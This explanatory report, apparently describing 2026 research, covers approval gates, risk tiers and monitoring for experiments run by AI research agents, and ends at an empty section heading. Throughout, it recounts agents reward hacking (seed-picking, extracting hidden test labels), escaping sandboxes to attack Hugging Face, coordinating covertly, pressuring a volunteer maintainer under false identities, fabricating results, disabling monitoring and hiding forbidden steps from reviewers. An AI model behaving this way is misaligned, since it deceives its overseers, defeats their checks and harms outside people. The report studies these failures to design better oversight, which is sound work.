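# Approval gates and monitoring for experiments proposed by AI research agents

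## How AI research agents run experiments and what an approval gate can stop

An AI research agent is an AI system that proposes research ideas, writes code to test them, runs the experiments on computers and reads the results. For example, an agent might train a small language model in a new way and measure whether the model improved. Some experiments concern alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. AI companies now run thousands of these agents, and someone has to decide which experiments may go ahead. An approval gate is a point that an experiment cannot pass until a named reviewer, human or model, has approved it. Monitoring means watching an experiment as it runs or reading its record afterwards.

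### One research loop, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), a study in which agents ran the whole research cycle themselves. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A model with half a billion parameters taught one with four billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

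The agents had a single number to raise, the "performance gap recovered" (PGR). Call the weak teacher's accuracy W, the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct labels S, and the accuracy that a new method reaches M. Then

PGR = (M − W) / (S − W)

With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, a method that reaches 70% would score 0.5.

Each loop started from an idea. The researchers gave every agent a different, deliberately vague direction, because agents without one soon converged on a few approaches. One resulting idea was to keep only the training examples whose weak labels fit the strong model's internal representation of the data. The plan was to extract those representations, check whether similar examples had the same label, keep the best-scoring half and train on that. The agent then wrote the code, using helper functions that the researchers supplied.

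Code also needs a run configuration, the settings it runs under, such as data paths, compute, network access, permissions and stopping rules. The researchers had set much of this in advance. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits the files, networks and tools it can reach, and the researchers had removed all the correct labels from it. A training run took less than two hours. The agent then sent the trained model's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR (0.75 for this idea). The agents posted findings to a shared forum, uploaded their code and chose what to try next.

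This loop has no obvious place for a gate, because the agents could train a model at any step. In development runs, Wen and colleagues found that a fixed sequence of idea, plan, code and full run worked worse. Under that sequence, agents started compute-heavy runs before testing the underlying assumption, whereas agents free to choose their own steps tried something smaller first. Requiring a written experiment plan before every run could cause the same problem. A gate only for compute-heavy or risky runs might avoid it, but the study did not test one.

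The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The comparison probably overstates the agents' advantage, because they could submit to the scoring server as often as they wanted and so were in effect tuning against the test set. The researchers' tests of the methods in other settings are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the same study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the gain was within the noise.

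The agents also cheated. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and the study turned up several kinds:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer.
- On coding, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, agents simply ran the program against tests.
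- Some agents tried many random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run), kept the luckiest model and built the next generation on it.
- Agents recovered some of the hidden test labels from the scoring server's replies.

None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the offending entries. It concludes that automated research needs both evaluations the agents cannot tamper with and people who inspect the methods as well as the results.

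### How much of the work agents do

The April study used a problem chosen because it suited automation, whereas figures from later in the year describe ordinary work inside the companies. The usual measure of AI involvement is a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (none) to AL5 (full autonomy). AL1 and AL2 cover light assistance. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 ("AI collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("AI leads"), it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. An AL5 system would find a problem, develop and test a solution and deploy it with no human involved.

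Anthropic applied the scale to itself in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

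These percentages look more precise than they are. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels, so Claude was assessing its own role in the work. The jump from under 1% to 26% is large enough that considerable grading error would not erase it, but an average can hide differences between lines of research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, points out that agents may already lead every task in one line of research while people still take some part in most work overall.

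Other measures show the same trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. Pistillo and colleagues put the share above 90% by November, and report that OpenAI's research organisation was by then using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put that ratio at 3.1 in mid-August. But these figures measure how much work agents do, not how much progress they make, and the agents still needed steering. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

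Outside confirmation is limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and concluded that the company was developing its models about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised a further finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this.

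### What people still decide

Pistillo and colleagues divide research decisions into direction-setting and authorization. Direction-setting covers which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorization covers go/no-go decisions that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if wrong, such as whether to start a costly training run or deploy a model.

Authorization still rests with people. OpenAI writes that its people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The broadest outside evidence is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in which all four companies took part. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) reports that METR saw no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget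 decisions. However, the assessment closed in mid-March, before most of the rise in AI-led work at Anthropic.

Agents already make some of the lower-level decisions about research direction. In the April study, people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents designed every experiment. Kanke had six models propose 415 small experiments based on recent papers, then had a separate agent attempt every one. Model judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. But there was no evidence that the experiment an agent ranked first was better than the one it wrote down first. An organisation with more proposals than it has the computing power to run should not rely on the agents' own rankings.

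Few public rules specify who approves an individual experiment, which is larger than a single line of code but smaller than a research agenda. Anthropic is considering human review and approval of "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but Pistillo and colleagues note that it has not yet said which.

### Four harms, and when a reviewer could see them

**Effects outside the sandbox.** In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that over several months more than 1,000 of the company's agents used at least one previously unknown software flaw to leave environments meant to isolate them. Review before a run can remove some of this risk. The run configuration lists network access, credentials and permissions, and a reviewer can refuse any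 that the experiment does not need. But a reviewer could not have found an unknown flaw by reading the configuration. Only monitoring could have detected its use, and the remedy was disruptive. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

Some experiments are meant to produce something harmful. A model organism, for example, is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a harmful trait, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it. Prior review works best for these experiments, because an honest plan has to name the trait and the training data will contain it. Waiting until after the run is a poor substitute, because the finished model stays on disk, where someone could copy or use it, and tests may not reveal what it is. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment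 evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Reviewers have much less evidence to work with when training produces the harmful trait by accident.

**Damage to oversight.** An experiment can weaken the monitors, evaluations or training data that people use to oversee other models. A reviewer who reads the code can catch an edit to a monitor or a request for write access to an evaluation's files. But agents do not always request approval, and OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Gradual damage is harder to see. Pistillo and colleagues worry that an agent in charge of a research programme could steer it towards model designs that are difficult to monitor. If each experiment looked harmless on its own, a gate that reviews them one at a time would approve them all.

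**False results that others rely on.** METR's report on the four companies documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including by fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Review before a run helps least with this problem. It can catch a badly designed test, and a careful reader of the code would probably have noticed an agent running programs it was supposed to judge. Seed-picking is harder to catch this way, because every run looks proper and the fault lies in which one the agent kept. Checks after the run can also fail. Wen and colleagues tested methods on harder data from the same field, a standard way to expose shortcuts, but the shortcuts still worked in mathematics and coding. They recommend trying every method on entirely new datasets. The most important check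 on results therefore comes after the run and before anyone builds on them.

### How the gate and the monitoring fit together

Suppose an agent wants to train a model organism. It submits the experiment plan, the code and the run configuration, and the run cannot start until they are approved. All three go to a reviewer model, a separate model or a separate call to the same model, whose only job is to approve or reject what an agent proposes. An organisation may prefer to use a trusted model as the reviewer, meaning one that it judges unlikely to work against its developers. Trusted models are often weaker than the agents they review and may not understand everything the agent has written, while a second copy of the agent's own model may share its blind spots. For an experiment this risky, a person would also have to sign off. Once approved, the run starts under exactly the configuration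 that the reviewers saw, and monitoring begins. The monitor reads the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs, and can stop a run that departs from the plan. If the agent wants a new data source or wider network access, it goes back to the gate. Some monitors also block individual actions, which can blur the boundary between monitoring and approval. Mint reports that every action on Anthropic's main internal platform goes through an automated check before it executes, and that in August the check stopped about one in 47,000. This check is still monitoring because it rules on one action at a time in a run that is already under way and doesn't assess whether the experiment should have started.

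## Sorting experiments into risk tiers

Most experiments that agents propose are dull and safe, and a committee that read them all would have little attention left for the dangerous ones. An organisation can avoid this by sorting experiments into four risk tiers, each with its own kind of review. Tier 0 experiments are only logged. A reviewer model checks Tier 1 plans, a named person signs off Tier 2 plans, and a standing review board must approve Tier 3 plans before the experiments can start.

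A risk tier applies to each experiment rather than to the model that proposes it, because the same agent might run a harmless test in the morning and request internet access in the afternoon. Many existing safety rules apply to models at public release, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), such rules miss the risks of automated research. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as something designers can set separately from capability, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Risk tiers let an organisation set an agent's autonomy for each experiment.

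### Six criteria

Reversibility is the first criterion because it determines how much depends on the decision to approve an experiment. If a training run produces a bad model, someone can delete it and lose only the time and compute. But nobody can recall an email that an agent has sent to a stranger, or model weights that outsiders have downloaded. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar test to government intervention, which they would confine to AI development activities that could cause "serious and irreversible harms". Seriousness matters too, because some irreversible actions, such as an agent overwriting its own scratch notes, don't need review.

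Who an experiment can harm depends on what it can reach outside its sandbox. An experiment that reads a stored copy of a dataset can harm only the project, whereas one that browses the live web can affect people who never agreed to take part. For agents that work on improving AI, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends strict sandboxes with no external web access and no ability to acquire computing power independently. Some research needs live data, so this is too strict to apply to every experiment, but it is a good default, and a plan should have to justify each departure from it. Access to internal systems also matters. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that research agents inside AI companies have insider-level access to the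 most sensitive code, data and models. An experiment with no internet connection can still do damage if it can write to the company's main code repository.

The third criterion is what the run produces. Most runs produce numbers and perhaps a small model. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the product was a succession of new research agents. The compute and network settings of such a run might look ordinary, but the agents it produces can propose and run their own experiments. Whoever approves the run is therefore also approving the creation of agents that nobody has reviewed yet.

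Compute matters because large runs are expensive and can produce more capable models. The ZGCM Team's *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model built with heavy use of agents, shows how much run sizes can vary within one project. The team chose a design by training several candidates, each on 10 billion tokens (word fragments) using eight GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. The general pre-training corpus for the final model held about 4.2 trillion tokens, roughly 400 times as many. An error in one of the small runs would have wasted little compute. But compute alone is a poor guide to risk, because an agent can cause serious trouble on the open internet while using very little of it.

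Changes to monitoring or evaluation code need closer review than their size suggests, because they can hide other mistakes. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis in which researchers at Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI warn that companies may gradually trim monitoring rules that have never flagged a real problem. An agent could easily propose such a cut while tidying up a slow pipeline. The change would be small and easy to reverse, but nobody would know to reverse it, because the removed rule would have supplied the evidence that it was needed.

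Finally, a reviewer needs to know whether the output feeds a production model, meaning one that the organisation deploys. Errors in that model reach users, and they can also reach later research if the model powers the next generation of agents. This link is easy to miss when an experiment is small. The ZGCM Team's search for a good mixture of training data would have needed no review if judged by size alone, because it used a model of only 0.3 billion parameters, but the team used the results to set the recipe for the model it released.

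### The precedent in biology

Biology laboratories in the United States already sort experiments into risk tiers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA and RNA that people have combined or made artificially. Section III of the guidelines divides experiments into six categories. The local reviewer is the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) where the work takes place. The table follows a summary by Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU).

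| Category | What must happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | The NIH director and the IBC approve before work starts | Giving a microorganism a drug-resistance trait it is not known to acquire naturally |
| III-B | The NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC approve before work starts | Making molecules with genes for toxins that kill vertebrates in minute doses |
| III-C | The IBC approves before work starts | Transferring such DNA or RNA into a human research participant |
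| III-D | The IBC approves before work starts | Growing more than 10 litres of modified organisms |
| III-E | The researcher notifies the IBC when work begins | Making molecules that contain no more than two-thirds of the genome of a virus that infects animals or plants |
| III-F | Exempt | Handling DNA that is outside any cell or virus and that nobody has altered to enter cells |

III-E is the most useful category for AI research. Researchers only have to notify the committee when work begins, so they lose no time waiting, and the committee can ask questions while the experiment is under way. Tier 0 is based on this idea. Logging an experiment on a computer takes almost no effort, so an organisation has little reason to exempt any experiment completely, as III-F does.

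Breeding genetically modified rodents falls under III-E if the lowest level of biological containment is enough, and under III-D if the animals require a higher level. The containment an experiment needs therefore helps to decide who reviews it. MTSU notes that some synthetic molecules are exempt because they cannot replicate, insert themselves into DNA or produce a potent toxin, but deliberately transferring them into a person can end the exemption despite these features. Researchers cannot add to the exempt list themselves. The NIH director decides which further classes pose no significant risk, after expert advice and public comment.

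The parallel has limits. The NIH published a draft policy in August 2026, so the categories may change. They also depend largely on things a biologist can identify in advance, such as the potency of a toxin or the risk group of a microbe. Even when a machine-learning plan names its base model and training data, everyone may still be unsure what the trained model will do. Categories III-A and III-B also require approval from outside the institution, while the top tier for AI experiments described here requires approval only from the organisation's own board.

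### Proposals for AI

The public proposals for AI are less detailed. In their November 2026 report for Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that policymakers draw up a general list of consequential decisions, so that each company can state which ones it reserves for people. Their examples are:

- approving a costly pre-training run (the first and largest stage of training a model)
- scaling up experiments
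- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening oversight of AI agents
- using a saved version of a model as the basis for further development
- approving, delaying or pausing development or deployment on the strength of a risk assessment
- deprecating, retiring or replacing models

Elsewhere they add shutting down agents or training runs to the list. The items are suggestions for a disclosure standard, and the report does not rank them or require that any particular one stay with people. A company that adopted the list would still need thresholds, because "scaling up experiments" could mean going from one GPU to two. The list does cover safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents, which Pistillo and colleagues observe are missing from Epoch AI's earlier catalogue of research tasks, though that catalogue includes choosing the next experiment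 and committing large amounts of compute.

RAND's paper focuses on the agent running the experiment. Pistillo and colleagues report that Sarma and colleagues identify several factors that determine how much oversight a research agent needs, including its autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues would measure autonomy alongside the agent's permissions and resources. To explain why, they compare an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that designs new models and works on their alignment. The first makes only operational decisions, however good it is at the job, while the second could influence both how a successor is trained and how people test it. This suggests moving an experiment to a higher risk tier when its agent has broader permissions than the experiment needs, though removing the extra permissions is usually easier.

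*Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), sorts whole AI systems into tiers by expected harm, which combines a harm's likelihood and severity. In its illustration, an 85% chance of a minor harm might be acceptable and a 95% chance too high, while for a serious harm 1% might be acceptable and 5% too high. The memo recommends that developers decide in advance how to respond to each tier, then reclassify a system at set points from before pre-training until after deployment.

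Fixing the response in advance also works well for experiments, because it leaves less to argue about when somebody is waiting for an answer. The probabilities are harder to apply, because nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a particular training run will go seriously wrong. The memo also acknowledges that the severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate. It recommends working through scenarios when numbers fail, and tiering by capability when scenarios fail too. Observable features of an experiment, such as its network access, are an even rougher substitute, but two reviewers will usually agree about them.

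### A table of tiers

The following table combines the six criteria with the structure of the NIH categories and the decisions that Pistillo and colleagues list. No organisation is known to use it in this form.

| Criterion | Tier 0: logged only | Tier 1: reviewer model | Tier 2: named person | Tier 3: review board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Deleting the run's files undoes it | Restoring a backup undoes it | Undoing it is slow or costly | Nobody can undo it, and the harm could be serious |
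| Reach | No access outside the sandbox | Read-only access to approved internal data | Access to a short list of outside sites, or a closed test of hacking skill | Open internet access, or control of systems that other people use |
| Product | Measurements, or a small model deleted afterwards | An ordinary model or dataset that the project keeps | A new research agent, or a small model with a harmful trait | A harmful trait in a model as capable as those in production |
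| Compute | Within the project's standing allowance | Somewhat above the allowance | Enough to delay other projects | A major training run |
| Monitoring and evaluation code | Unchanged | Changes to a private copy | Changes to a shared evaluation | Any weakening of monitoring on working agents |
| Link to production | None | Guides later experiments | Sets data or settings for a production model | Supplies the model that the organisation will deploy or build on |

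An experiment goes into the highest tier that any row of the table assigns it. Averaging the rows would let five harmless answers dilute one alarming answer, so a cheap, brief experiment with open internet access would be rated moderate. Using the highest tier does place some safe experiments too high. A board that keeps seeing the same type of safe experiment in a high tier should change the table, much as the NIH director can add to the list of exemptions.

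Changing a plan can also lower its tier. Caputo and colleagues allow for measures that move a system down a tier, and the same approach works for experiments. For example, if the agent gives up write access it did not need, the row that raised the tier no longer applies. The new tier should take effect only once the run configuration has changed, because a promise in the plan not to use the access does not reduce the risk.

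### Three plans

**Plan A is a settings sweep on a small open model.** An agent proposes to train the same model 50 times with different learning rates (the size of each training adjustment) to see which works best. The model's weights are already public, the sandbox has no network connection, and the sweep fits within the project's compute allowance. Every row gives Tier 0, so the agent records the plan and starts. Requiring approval could do harm by discouraging the small first tests that helped the agents in Anthropic's April study.

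If someone wants to use the winning settings from a sweep for a production model, as the ZGCM Team did with its data mixture, that decision belongs in Tier 2. It is best to treat it as a new request and keep the sweep in its original tier. Otherwise, every small experiment would need a signature because its results might prove useful later.

In **Plan B**, an agent proposes a security evaluation to measure how well a new model can find and exploit software flaws, in an exercise connected to the open internet. The plan trains nothing, needs little compute and produces only a score. Its reach alone puts it in Tier 3, and the events of 2026 show why reach should override the other rows.

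In August AISI reported on 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge involving seven models. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, in ten of the runs. Seventeen came from runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer of a real piece of software to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

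AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full abilities, and some of its prompts were misconfigured. The rate of one run in twelve is therefore not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, and OpenAI objected that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. But plan B would recreate much the same conditions. In some runs, agents also went beyond their instructions when they could have completed the task as intended, so a solvable test and a clear prompt would not have been enough to prevent this.

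Other evaluations reached outside systems by different routes. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in *Scientific American* that earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had an internet connection by accident, while OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment before the attack on Hugging Face. The chance that a gate would have helped differs from case to case. AISI deliberately allowed network access, so a board could have asked who would be watching. The institute's general monitoring did pick up unusual traffic, but it had no purpose-built monitoring of the evaluation in real time. An accidental connection will not appear in a plan, so somebody has to compare the plan with the actual configuration and test the connection. For OpenAI's agents, neither the plan nor the configuration would have given any warning. National Law Review's *When AI Runs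 Itself* says that the company did not detect the activity until one of the targets began tracking the attack.

This last case is why the table puts even a closed test of hacking skill in Tier 2. The test measures the same abilities an agent would need to escape the sandbox, and the sandbox is weakest against the models most worth testing. If the agent revised plan B to use copies of websites on an isolated network, a named person could approve it. The evaluation would be less realistic, and its score might be a weaker guide to what the model could do against real defences. A board can still approve the realistic version if it requires live monitoring.

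**Plan C would create a model organism of deception.** The agent proposes to train a small open model to lie about its goals, so that researchers can test methods for detecting lies. The plan falls into Tier 2 because it produces a deceptive model, even though the sandbox is closed, the compute is modest, and the model will never be used in production. The person who signs off on the plan should decide where the model will be stored, how its files will be labelled, who can load it, and when someone will delete it.

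Training a small model to deceive in a closed environment ranks below a routine security test because the model has few opportunities to hurt anyone and the people working with it know what it is. If the starting model is as capable as those in production, the experiment should go to the board. Standard alignment evaluations can miss deliberate misalignment, so if staff mislabelled a copy of the finished model, routine testing might not reveal the mistake. Some organisations may prefer to send every first attempt at a harmful trait to Tier 3, which would be reasonable while such experiments are few.

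### How sorting goes wrong

An agent that chooses its own risk tier has an incentive to choose a low one, at least if its success depends on finishing experiments. It may also misjudge the tier by mistake. Human review at the end does not fully correct for this, because the reviewer sees the agent's description along with the work. Help Net Security reports that people who review agents' code tend to accept the stated intent, which makes their review less independent.

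The agent proposing an experiment should not choose its risk tier. A simple program can assign a provisional tier from the run configuration and the files the code would change, and choose a higher tier when information is missing. It can mostly determine reach, compute and changes to monitoring code this way. Predicting what a run will produce, and whether anyone could undo it, takes judgement, so a reviewer model should examine the code and data before it sees the agent's summary. The agent may ask for a higher tier but never a lower one. This system needs upkeep, and it will delay harmless experiments whose configuration looks suspicious. It also depends on how well its tiers are defined. Pistillo and colleagues similarly note that the classifiers companies use to block agents' actions stop only what somebody has already defined as risky.

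Splitting a project into small runs is harder to police, because a limit on each run doesn't limit the project's total. If any run of more than 1,000 GPU-hours needs a signature, forty runs of 900 GPU-hours each would use 36,000 without one. The splitting may not be deliberate, since a sweep like plan A naturally consists of many small runs.

Pistillo and colleagues would count compute, along with access to training runs and evaluations, for each agent or for each group of agents able to coordinate. They give the example of OpenAI using around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A limit that was small for each agent would have allowed the group an enormous total. The rule is therefore to give each project a shared allowance over a fixed period and set its risk tier by the total. This will sometimes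 put a busy team in a higher tier even though its experiments are unrelated. Someone other than the agents also has to decide where one project ends and the next begins, which will take people more time than adding up the compute. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much compute AI-directed experiments receive, so outsiders cannot currently check the totals.

Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result without anyone deliberately splitting up the work. Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* traces the Hugging Face incident to what seems to have been a trivial mistake in May, when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed and the model tried to ask other models for it. Agents in separate tests were soon helping each other. By 4 July, some had gained administrative privileges and caused a service outage. OpenAI revoked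 the privileges, removed the messaging platform and continued training, but within days the agents had found another way to communicate, and the attack followed. A reviewer who looked at each test separately would have seen an ordinary security exercise.

Every run should start in a clean environment and leave nothing behind for the next one. AISI found that agents in its tests had left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. Anything an experiment produces should also carry that experiment's tier, so that a later run using it starts at the same tier. The drawback is that tiers then spread. If a Tier 3 experiment produces a popular dataset, everything built on it goes to the board until someone examines the dataset and clears it. If an organisation cannot spare people for that work, trivial cases will fill its board's agenda.

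Inherited tiers do not catch gradual changes in who makes decisions. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux warns that thousands of reasonable decisions to delegate can leave no human really deciding anything. He suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations and how wide its authority has become. Help Net Security describes a similar drift as permission exceptions accumulate. Exceptions should therefore expire unless a person renews them, and someone should periodically review a whole line of research as a single proposal. These checks take experienced people away from new requests, but some are justified even when the risk per run is very small. If each run had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm in 10,000 runs would be almost 10%.

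Compute thresholds become outdated. The ZGCM Team estimates that its methods reach a given level of pre-training performance about 4.2 times faster than a comparable older recipe. The figure is rough because the team multiplied four separate gains, one of which rests on exploratory evidence. If it holds, a run that once needed 1,000 GPU-hours now needs about 240, and a threshold of 500 would no longer catch it. Routine experiments also grow as organisations buy more hardware, so an old threshold can stop runs that have become ordinary.

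Many researchers doubt that anyone can do the obvious fix well, which is to base the threshold on what a run could produce instead of its size. *Comprehension Audits* cites a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, yet respondents were sceptical about defining effective red lines for it. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A compute limit is an extreme case because it is very concrete and only loosely connected to harm. It is still worth having as one row among six, provided that it has an expiry date and someone resets it by checking what the same amount of compute can now train. Those checks take compute and staff time, and each reset will move some familiar experiments into a different tier. If the date passes with no reset, runs near the old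 limit should go up a tier, so that people have a reason to do the checks promptly.

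## Model review of the plan, the code and the run configuration

A reviewer model reads every submission above Tier 0, even when a person or a board makes the final decision. It can judge only what the agent provides, so the organisation first has to specify what a submission must contain.

### What the agent submits

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which research agents had to write a short paper about each training method before trying it. Each short paper gave the motivation, at least five related works, the training objective as an equation, the data sources and the training settings. The agent also had to declare which outside models it used and confirm that it used no test data. One sample concerns sycophancy, here meaning abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back. The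 agent proposed to challenge a small model's answers and train the model to prefer a reply that keeps the answer over one that gives in.

That format suited a study in which the researchers had already fixed the hardware and the time limit. A general gate needs more parts, so the table extends the format to eight, using the sycophancy method as the example. The last two entries in the example column, and the side effect in the row above them, are illustrative.

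| Part | What the agent supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question the run should answer | Does this training make a small model less sycophantic? |
| Method | Every step, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it | Preference training on pairs of replies to a challenge |
| Data sources | Every dataset, and every model that generates data | Questions from an open dataset, replies from the small model itself |
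| Exact code | All the files that will run, including those that build the data | The training program and its helper files |
| Run configuration | Data paths, compute, network access and permissions | One GPU for about 30 minutes |
| Expected effects | The predicted result and likely side effects | Fewer reversals under pressure, perhaps weaker instruction-following |
| Stopping rules | What ends the run early, and which program enforces it | The launcher stops the run at the time limit |
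| Trained model | Where the weights go, who can load them and when someone deletes them | Deleted after scoring unless the method leads the ranking |

Chen and colleagues told the agents not to claim any outcome in advance, which discourages overselling, but predictions about side effects are useful at an approval gate. In their study, the best method for each of the ten problems lowered the model's score on a test of instruction-following, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All the drops were within the margin of error, so the automatic check on general abilities passed them. Requiring agents to name likely side effects beforehand would have given readers a reason to look more closely at that test.

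### The August 2026 study

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the new method closed:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

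The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five such shares. This mean falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not win by exploiting a single weak test.

The review began when the agent finished its short paper. The system froze the text under a permanent identifier before anyone had seen a result, and later attached the same text to the result. The agent therefore could not claim afterwards that it had been testing a different idea.

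Next, a separate Claude Opus 4.8 reviewer (the study calls it a monitor) read the code and checked it against three rules. The agent could not write training data using its own abilities or copy behaviour from another frontier model. It could not use benchmark or evaluation data in any form. It also could not use a larger model to generate data. These rules were needed because the study was testing whether the methods worked without a stronger model to imitate.

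A second reviewer compared the paper with the code. It rejected a method if the code did something materially different, or if the paper left out a detail that a reader would need to reproduce the run. The sycophancy example shows why this matters. Its training objective was

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(h)/q(h)) − log(p(r)/q(r)) ] )

h is the reply that holds to the answer, and r is the reply that reverses it. The model in training gives them probabilities p, and a frozen copy of the original model gives them probabilities q. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls the strength of the effect. Lowering the loss makes h more likely relative to r. If the code mistakenly swapped h and r, the run would train the model to be more sycophantic. None of the three rules would catch this, because the data would be the same, but a careful comparison of the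 code with the paper could.

Approval applied only to the exact code that the reviewers had read, so any edit required another review. A separate evaluator scored only approved methods, which gave the agents a strong reason to seek approval. The researchers also hid one benchmark for each failure under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, and the top-ranked method for every failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The best methods outscored ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures for which the researchers submitted any, though they could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

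After the runs, models also checked the trajectories for cheating. Software split each trajectory into chunks, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored every chunk from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (a cheat that the agent carried out). A trajectory was flagged if any chunk scored 4 or more. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the flagged trajectories in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601, or 2.4%. This count includes failed attempts to cheat.

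In 26 of the 39 trajectories, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some trajectories included more than one of these behaviors. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, through a lucky rerun, and none became a method that the study reports.

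The 2.4% is not the miss rate of the review before the runs. Most of the 26 re-runs probably gave a code reviewer nothing to find, because they used the same code it had already approved. The figure could also be too low, since nobody knows how many attempts got past both checks. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the later check caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection. To measure the miss rate, the researchers would need to test the review on flaws they had planted.

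### How well models do this kind of review

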